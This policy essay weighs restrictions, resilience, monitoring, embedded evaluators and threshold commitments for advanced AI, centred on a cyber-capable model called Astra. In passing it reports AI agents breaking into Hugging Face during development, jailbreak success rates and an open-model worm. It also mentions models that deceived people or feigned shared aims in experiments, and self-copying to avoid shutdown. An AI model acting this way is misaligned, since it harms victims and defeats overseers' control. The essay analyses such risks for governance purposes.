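*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows how such defences can work at three points. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. A company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that the criminal sends fewer emails. It can train employees to recognise the emails, so that fewer succeed. It can also plant false documents on its computers, so that a successful thief gains less.

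Bernardi and colleagues agree that restrictions become less effective as AI spreads. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. But they want adaptation to complement restrictions rather than replace them.

The British response to Astra fits this approach. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, advised organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, repair flaws within hours instead of days, and practise recovering from an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he believes the necessary tools already exist and only the urgency is new. But he acknowledged that none of the advice was new, which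 suggests that many organisations had already heard it and not followed it.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit this weakness. They describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming, and note that it has taken no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, where opposing camps agree. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local services to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. A government choosing what to do about Astra should therefore compare a restriction with the defences it is likely to build rather than with ideal ones.

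Delay and resilience may also depend on each other. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have computers that a model like Astra could break into, and a restriction keeps such models from criminals for four months. If 100 hospitals a month repair their systems, the number exposed falls from 1,000 to 600 by the end. If only 10 a month do, 960 are still exposed. A short restriction therefore does much more good if the government uses the time to get systems repaired. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, since they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

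Derek Thompson, the journalist whose essay they were answering, thinks AI may not give society time to adapt, as earlier technologies did. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises their account of AI's economic effects, then asks what happens if it is wrong. AI that writes its own code might build a better model, which could then build an even better one. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not turn themselves into "fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that AI will reach this kind of self-improvement by 2028.

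According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal because it develops abilities that even its makers don't expect, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. They object that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants, and acknowledge that they had to infer the likely ones. But his argument shows a limit of resilience. A hospital can prepare for stolen passwords or a lost connection, but preparing for an ability that nobody has imagined is much harder.

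*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* recommends that governments stop relying solely on predictions and build resilience, including the ability to adapt as they learn more. Three researchers wrote the 2026 guide with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. This approach doesn't rule out restrictions, and one that kept a dangerous model's weights private would preserve the ability to change course.

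Kapoor and Narayanan would probably have accepted OpenAI's decision to give defenders early access to Astra's strongest functions, and opposed a government licence for the model. OpenAI has since tried to separate defenders from attackers more precisely. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes a version of Astra trained to look for flaws only in systems that a researcher has permission to test. If such versions work, restricting the general model would hinder defenders less.

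### Restricting AI before there is proof

Resilience, the ability to survive harm and recover from it, offers little help against a risk that could leave no survivors. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that developers of the most advanced systems should have to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable. They wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable future systems and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. Under their proposal, rules would tighten automatically if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. A government would still need evidence of what AI could do, but could act before there was evidence of harm.

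Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted cyberattacks, wars and biological weapons. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. If it pursued the wrong aims, it might take control permanently, and nobody could then learn from the mistake and write a better rule.

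They say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that this is far too high to accept. They point out that society takes strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Other forecasters give much lower figures, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, but even that would justify strict precautions if a risk hundreds of times smaller than 10% does.

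Their proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the three American state laws. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would check how people used AI chips, and nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 H100s, widely used AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI. The proposal at least answers Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where restrictions would stop, although it would also ban some research and governments could change the limits later.

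Scher and colleagues also believe that AI has a bottleneck. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies make. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that chip controls can't take back a model people have already downloaded, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Both sides may be partly right, since controlling chips could slow the creation of more powerful models but would do much less to stop criminals from using abilities that models already have.

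The chip bottleneck would also weaken over time. If better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a tenth every two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into such methods. That makes their treaty more likely to work, but it also intrudes much more on scientists' freedom.

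They acknowledge that a halt would also give up beneficial AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also concede that governments currently lack the political will to agree to one.

The best reply is that a halt might also be hard to reverse. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Researchers have not agreed on a test for that, and developers would have to prove the safety of something they were not allowed to build. The officials and inspectors running the treaty would hold great power and might be reluctant to give it up. The comparison with nuclear power can also support a less drastic policy, because most governments that worry about reactor accidents license reactors instead of banning them. Scher and colleagues answer that regulators couldn't license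 superintelligence this way, because nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

Bengio and his co-authors would probably have wanted OpenAI to convince an independent regulator that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Scher and colleagues' treaty would almost certainly have barred OpenAI from training Astra at all, though to prevent superintelligence rather than cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues would probably find its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, more alarming. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets the company's High threshold for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems.

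### Disagreements about facts

One factual question is how much time a restriction would gain. Epoch's four-month estimate covers general ability. In Epoch's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model scored about as well on cyber skills as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On that estimate, an open model with Astra's hacking skills would arrive in March or April 2027 instead of January.

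Neither date is certain. Open models might take longer to match Astra if it was a bigger advance than usual, but the gap may be smaller for some kinds of attack. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a brief Russian news report, says that an open Chinese model completed 73% of test tasks on simulated networks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's best restricted model. This is a second-hand account of one company's tests, so it should count for less than Epoch's estimates.

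It is also unclear how long defenders need. A company can sometimes repair a known flaw in hours, but a hospital may take years to replace an old scanner that nobody can update. A seven-month delay would give the company plenty of time but be almost useless to the hospital. People may therefore disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile because they have different victims in mind.

Reversibility depends on which step a government is trying to prevent. OpenAI runs Astra on computers it controls, so it can withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards. It tightened them for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Infobae reports that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted cyber work. But OpenAI can't undo an attack that has already happened. A developer that publishes a model of similar ability in 2027 won't be able to take it back, and an American order blocking Astra would not bind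 a developer in China. A government worried mainly about irreversible steps might therefore put more effort into an agreement on open models than into Astra.

People also disagree about whether safeguards and restrictions work. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a criminal can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. The true chance could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and watches suspicious accounts. It could also be higher for someone with a reliable method.

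### Disagreements about who must prove what

Better measurements could settle some of these questions, but not who should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, whoever bears that burden will usually fail to meet it, so the choice of who bears it can decide the outcome. The table gives an interpretation of who would bear it under each view for a model like Astra.

| View | Who would have to prove what | Mistake its holders most want to avoid |
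|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues; Casado | The government, that the model adds enough danger to justify a ban | A costly rule against a small danger |
| Casper and colleagues | The developer must produce the evidence, but the government must still justify a ban | Remaining ignorant because nobody had to look |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | The government, that better defences would not be enough | A lasting expansion of government power |
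| Bengio and his co-authors; Scher and colleagues | The developer, that the risks are acceptable | A disaster that nobody can undo |

Two people could agree that Astra had a 5% chance of contributing to a major attack on hospitals and still disagree about releasing it. One might think OpenAI has no right to impose that risk on patients who never agreed to it, and the other that a government has no right to take a useful tool from millions of people because a few might misuse it. Both object to harm that falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

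The burden of proof could depend on what a model can do. A government could allow ordinary models unless it had evidence against them, but once a model showed dangerous abilities on an agreed test, the developer would have to prove that the model should be allowed. This would fit both the seventeen scholars' blueprint and Bengio and his co-authors' automatic rules. The two groups would probably still disagree about how dangerous a model must be before the burden shifts to the developer, and Scher and colleagues would say that for superintelligence it should have shifted already.

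## Who should do the monitoring, and what does it cost?

An agreed test of dangerous abilities is useful only if somebody competent runs it and other people can trust the result. A company can easily influence monitors whom it pays or admits by invitation. Monitoring probably costs the largest developers little money, but the American laws on frontier developers miss most of the people who build things with AI. Covering everyone would mean watching what people do on their own computers. That would be harmful, although many supporters of monitoring assume that it costs little and harms nobody.

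### The price of paperwork

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated what the law's duties would cost. A supporting study estimated the hours each task would take and multiplied them by a wage. For a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000, the Commission put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 and verification at a further €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's cost, a noticeable expense for a small firm. But the estimate predates ChatGPT and doesn't cover the safety frameworks and incident reports that American states now require from the largest developers.

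An invented example gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a developer employs 25 people at $400,000 each to write reports and help auditors, which comes to $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company just above $500 million, where California's heavier duties begin, and 0.02% for one with revenue of $50 billion. A start-up with revenue of $5 million would have to spend twice its revenue. Size thresholds therefore make a great difference. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that New York's limits on revenue and computing power spare smaller developers, but adds that "narrow doesn't mean light touch".

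Casper and colleagues call needless paperwork negligible but do not estimate its financial cost. They defend thresholds based on computing power as perhaps the only workable option until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, worries more about rules that differ between states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel where he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He argued that such conflicts cost small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from a state.

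CCIA's chief economist also estimated that replacing state AI laws with a national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no use for working out what it costs to report an incident.

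### Whether reporting leads to restriction

Companies may worry less about the cost of writing a report than about how others will use it. Casper and colleagues don't accept this as a reason to keep information from the public, but they concede that regulation and legal liability do gradually grow and that this can harm companies.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Whether or not any of those incidents came from OpenAI's own reports, a cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer to write less down. Legal duties can shrink as well as grow. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information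 Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

American aviation partly addresses the fear that reports will be used against the people who file them. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* similarly recommends stronger incentives for AI developers to report incidents voluntarily. Deciding how far the protection should go is difficult, since a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

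### Developers and the auditors they pay

Developers have the best access of any monitor. They hold the training records, the conversations and the results of failed tests, and they can act within minutes. But they also have the most to lose from bad news. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it told European regulators about the Australian health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason.

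Employees can correct some of this bias if they feel free to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would reduce what evaluators learn, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

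A paid auditor is more independent than an employee, but may lose a client by finding too much. Economists including Esther Duflo tested how serious this problem was in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors commonly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists randomly assigned some auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. The auditors working under these rules reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

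An AI regulator could copy much of that design by collecting fees from developers and choosing the auditors itself. The design would work less well for AI, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and safety is harder to measure than smoke. Schruers similarly says that lawmakers must first decide what an AI audit would measure.

So far, AI companies choose their own monitors. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside body that works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

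### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model may do harm while the company is using it internally before release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so testing the final version could not have caught them. Apollo markets itself as an evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound.

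In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR this access the following month, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Only METR has these terms, and evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three evaluator levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

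OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
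| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and how well its monitors work | The first assessment covers one training run and is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

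Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that OpenAI has not kept its chief executive's promise. He quotes Apollo's terms, which let Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

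In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It may do so, but for now OpenAI largely decides what the evaluators can examine.

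Even generous access is of limited use when only a few people have it. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. If each had read one of the agents' messages or files a minute for eight hours a day, they would have read 8,640 of the more than 70,000, or about an eighth. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

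Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A more basic difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't send them away. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, however honest its staff are.

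### Governments as monitors

A government can make access compulsory and pay its own staff, which removes the two main sources of an auditor's bias. OpenAI has supported a stronger federal role. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to make the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main institution for evaluating advanced models.

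Governments have biases of their own. One that relies on AI companies for economic growth may be reluctant to accept that their products are dangerous, and one that dislikes a particular company may examine it more harshly than its rivals. CNBC quotes President Trump praising AI executives for "tremendous self-policing", which suggests little enthusiasm for official inspection. Expertise is also scarce. Of the people who worked on Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment study of Californian policy, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge, but an official who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it.

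The bank model therefore seems better than any present arrangement, if copied properly. A regulator would appoint the evaluators, guarantee their access and charge developers for the evaluations. Groups such as METR could still supply most of the evaluators.

### Models that nobody supervises

All these arrangements concern a few large companies. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that can change its strategy as it spreads from computer to computer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses this case to argue that New York's law is too narrow. It adds that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. About half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such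 as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

Suppose a small company downloads an open model, uses it to build a debt-collecting agent and runs the agent on a rented server. The agent breaks into a hospital's records to find a debtor's address. The model's developer sees none of this. The server's owner may see only unusual traffic. The small company could discover the break-in from the agent's logs, but a law aimed at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations imposes no duty on the company.

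Matias and Zhang would base the rules on how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it has, and would extend incident reporting along the chain from the developer to the business using the agent. This would close much of the gap, but it would weaken the argument that reporting is cheap, because the duties would reach many of the small firms that size thresholds now exempt. Matias and Zhang suggest building systems that make reports cheaper to file, and they want common standards for incidents, without which reports from thousands of firms would be hard to compare.

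### Watching the users

A business can report what its own agent did without anyone spying on the public. But a criminal who runs an open model on a laptop won't report misusing it. To detect this before there is a victim, somebody would have to monitor the laptop or require its software to report on the owner.

Even the screening that developers already do reduces users' privacy. In the earlier invented example, a screening program flagged about 1,100 conversations for each one that was dangerous. The rest might include a novelist asking about poisons or a frightened person asking about a symptom, and a stranger might read what they wrote. If the law required developers to pass such conversations to the police, some people would stop asking these questions. The loss would be hard to measure because there would be no record of what people were afraid to ask.

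American law would also hinder the most intrusive measures. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. A rule that made every phone report how its owner used AI could give the government similar information without a warrant, and would probably face a legal challenge. Restrictions on sharing models also raise free speech questions. In a 2000 case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether the amendment protects a model's weights, because they are numbers that people can't read the way they read code.

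It is probably better not to monitor private use on personal computers and to accept the resulting gaps. Victims can often detect an attack without knowing who ran the model, as Hugging Face did. Arnold and Llerena (2026) use that case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for better rules on sharing information. Such rules would invade privacy much less than monitoring every user, though a victim's report comes too late to protect that victim.

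### States or Congress

In the United States, people who agree on these duties still dispute whether states may impose them. Congress could override state laws (preemption) but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this.

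OpenAI proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states. A bipartisan House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), became the FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "substantive", these are largely the duties that Casper and colleagues call process regulation. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

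The bill's ban on state rules appeals to companies because it would give them a single set of rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that states can try different approaches and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that if a court struck down the bill's transparency duties, the ban could survive, leaving developers subject to neither those duties nor state rules. The post says that adding one sentence to tie the two provisions together would fix this.

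Since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has proposed changing it to a federal "floor", which would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The National Governors Association takes a middle position. It wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and the states to govern how people use AI in areas that states already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

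A federal floor could be hard to apply. Suppose federal law required reports within 72 hours but covered only deaths, while a state allowed 15 days but also covered break-ins. Someone would have to decide which law was more protective, or compare them clause by clause. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office can reduce duplication by approving federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, so one report might satisfy both governments. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, so for most of 2027 American developers' duties will probably still come from state law.

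## When a warning comes, does anyone act on it?

Most of those state duties require a developer to write plans and report dangers. They specify much less about what anyone must do after a report arrives, and monitoring prevents harm only if somebody responds. In the earlier invented example, a sceptic who put the danger at 5% should have been willing to pay up to 26.5 for monitoring, assuming the government acted on every alarm. If it acts on only half of them, that maximum falls to about 13, and if it never acts, monitoring is worth nothing.

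### Promising a response in advance

One way to make a response more likely is to agree on it before the warning comes. A threshold commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated sign of danger appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example can be broken into five steps:

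1. Name a danger. A terrorist with no relevant training uses an AI model as an expert adviser on making a chemical or biological weapon.
2. Choose a sign of it. Here the sign is the model's ability to guide such a person through the work.
3. Fix a level. Karnofsky suggests a chance of success above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months.
4. State the measure owed. The developer may release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this help from it, and may keep it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't manage this has to wait.
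5. Say who checks. At first this would be the company's board and outside auditors, and later a regulator.

The level is hard to measure because researchers can't let novices try to build real weapons. They could ask novices to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play a future AI and answer novices' questions over chat, to learn where advice helps most. In 2024 most developers relied on much simpler tests, such as sets of biology questions. A model that answers these questions badly is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but one that answers them well may not be either, because the questions are easier than the real task.

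The developer also has to start work on safeguards before a model reaches the level. Suppose novices using today's model would succeed 2% of the time, and the rate triples with each new model, every six months. The next model would reach 6%, and the one after it, a year from now, would pass the level at 18%. If the safeguards take a year to build, the developer must begin now, when the rate is a fifth of the level. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the promised measures start when a model is getting close to the level.

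Karnofsky's main argument for these commitments is that people can agree on them without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Suppose safeguards cost 100 and testing costs 2. A sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will next year reach the level that triggers the safeguards, and a worried colleague thinks the chance is 60%. Requiring the safeguards immediately would cost 100 whoever was right. Under a threshold commitment, the sceptic expects to pay 7, mostly for safeguards he thinks will probably never be needed, and the colleague expects to pay 62 for safeguards she thinks are essential.

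This works only if both think the safeguards would be worth 100 once a model reached the level, and they may disagree about that too. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups' estimates would have stayed far apart even if evaluators had found an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Both might accept better security at that point, but a sceptic could reasonably refuse to stop all development. Threshold commitments probably make it easier to agree on light measures than on burdensome ones.

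### How a commitment can fail

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Centre for the Governance of AI blog). Each company wrote its own policy, so it could set the levels too high, measure them badly or change them before it had to act.

A level that is too high gives no useful warning. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's levels for AI research was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, and the next was the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic then replaced both with a single level, the ability to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model could replace every junior researcher without reaching this new level. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier levels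 with less demanding measures.

Changes to a commitment are harder to judge, because the company may have learned something or may just want to avoid the burden of keeping it. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic reason for stricter safeguards. It had come to think that the level of ability it first chose was not dangerous enough to need them. That could well be right, since the company had picked that level partly as a placeholder while it studied the threat.

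The timing of another change looks worse. In May 2025 Anthropic put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards into effect for the first time. The same month, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting around a model's restrictions, which wouldn't require stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders would have found it easier to trust if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

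OpenAI also changed its rules. In 2023 it promised to release a model only if safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, and to keep developing one only if they reduced it to High or lower. Its 2025 framework instead requires OpenAI to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient for a model at the High or Critical level. So when Astra reached Critical in 2026, OpenAI did not have to show that its safeguards had lowered the risk from Critical to Medium. It might have been able to, but either way OpenAI would have been assessing its own safeguards.

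*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a test for this kind of drift. It asks readers to imagine what commitments they would have written in 2020, and suggests that many would have promised a pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both in experiments, so the post concludes that companies should pause. The exercise is a useful check on people who keep raising the threshold for action. But someone in 2020 could also have chosen a poor warning sign, as Anthropic thinks it did with self-copying. And a promise that nobody made can't establish what companies are obliged to do now.

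Threshold commitments also suit some harms better than others. Karnofsky says they are designed for a small number of separate, preventable catastrophes. For harms that build up through many small events, such as discrimination, he thinks it may be better to notice the trend and react.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy was the best-known test of whether a company would bind itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The original version was more explicit, saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

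On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a much weaker promise. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a level would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its case was weak when it was unsure whether it had crossed one.

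Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and had come to favour economic growth and competitiveness over safety. It doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND says it is "currently not possible" to achieve the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model.

The remaining reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, less careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to study the best models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. The company will keep its existing safeguards, publish a roadmap of safety goals and report on the risks of its models every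 three to six months. It doesn't promise to adopt the stronger measures alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it thinks it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with similar models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed six months to make a model safe, it would delay for less than four months and could then proceed before finishing that work. Neither promise applies if it is level with one careless competitor, although that is probably when the industry would most need a company to stop.

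Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Karnofsky (2026) says the old pledge was distorting the company's judgement. He writes that everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force a pause and badly damage the company, which created enormous pressure to find that it fell short. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But such pressure is a serious problem for any threshold commitment in which the company that runs the test would also be harmed by a positive result.

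He also thinks the old policy did some good. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. That required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he believes it would not have happened without something like the policy. He concludes that a company responds best to a goal that is ambitious but achievable, which described the protection against misuse but not protection against the best state hackers.

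Critics replied in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a promise the company can change whenever it likes is not a commitment. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policies to lead to regulation, and that his 2024 paper had recommended "escape clauses" for a company whose competitors ignored the rules. Both points are in the paper, but they don't settle what other employees led people to believe. Another commenter pointed out that Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage.

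Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic later broadened it to cover any case in which a competitor was about to reach one of the levels without equivalent safeguards. They think admitting this is better than keeping a promise that nobody would honour. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

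The new policy leaves Anthropic to judge most of its own progress. Anthropic later added some oversight, in April, by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

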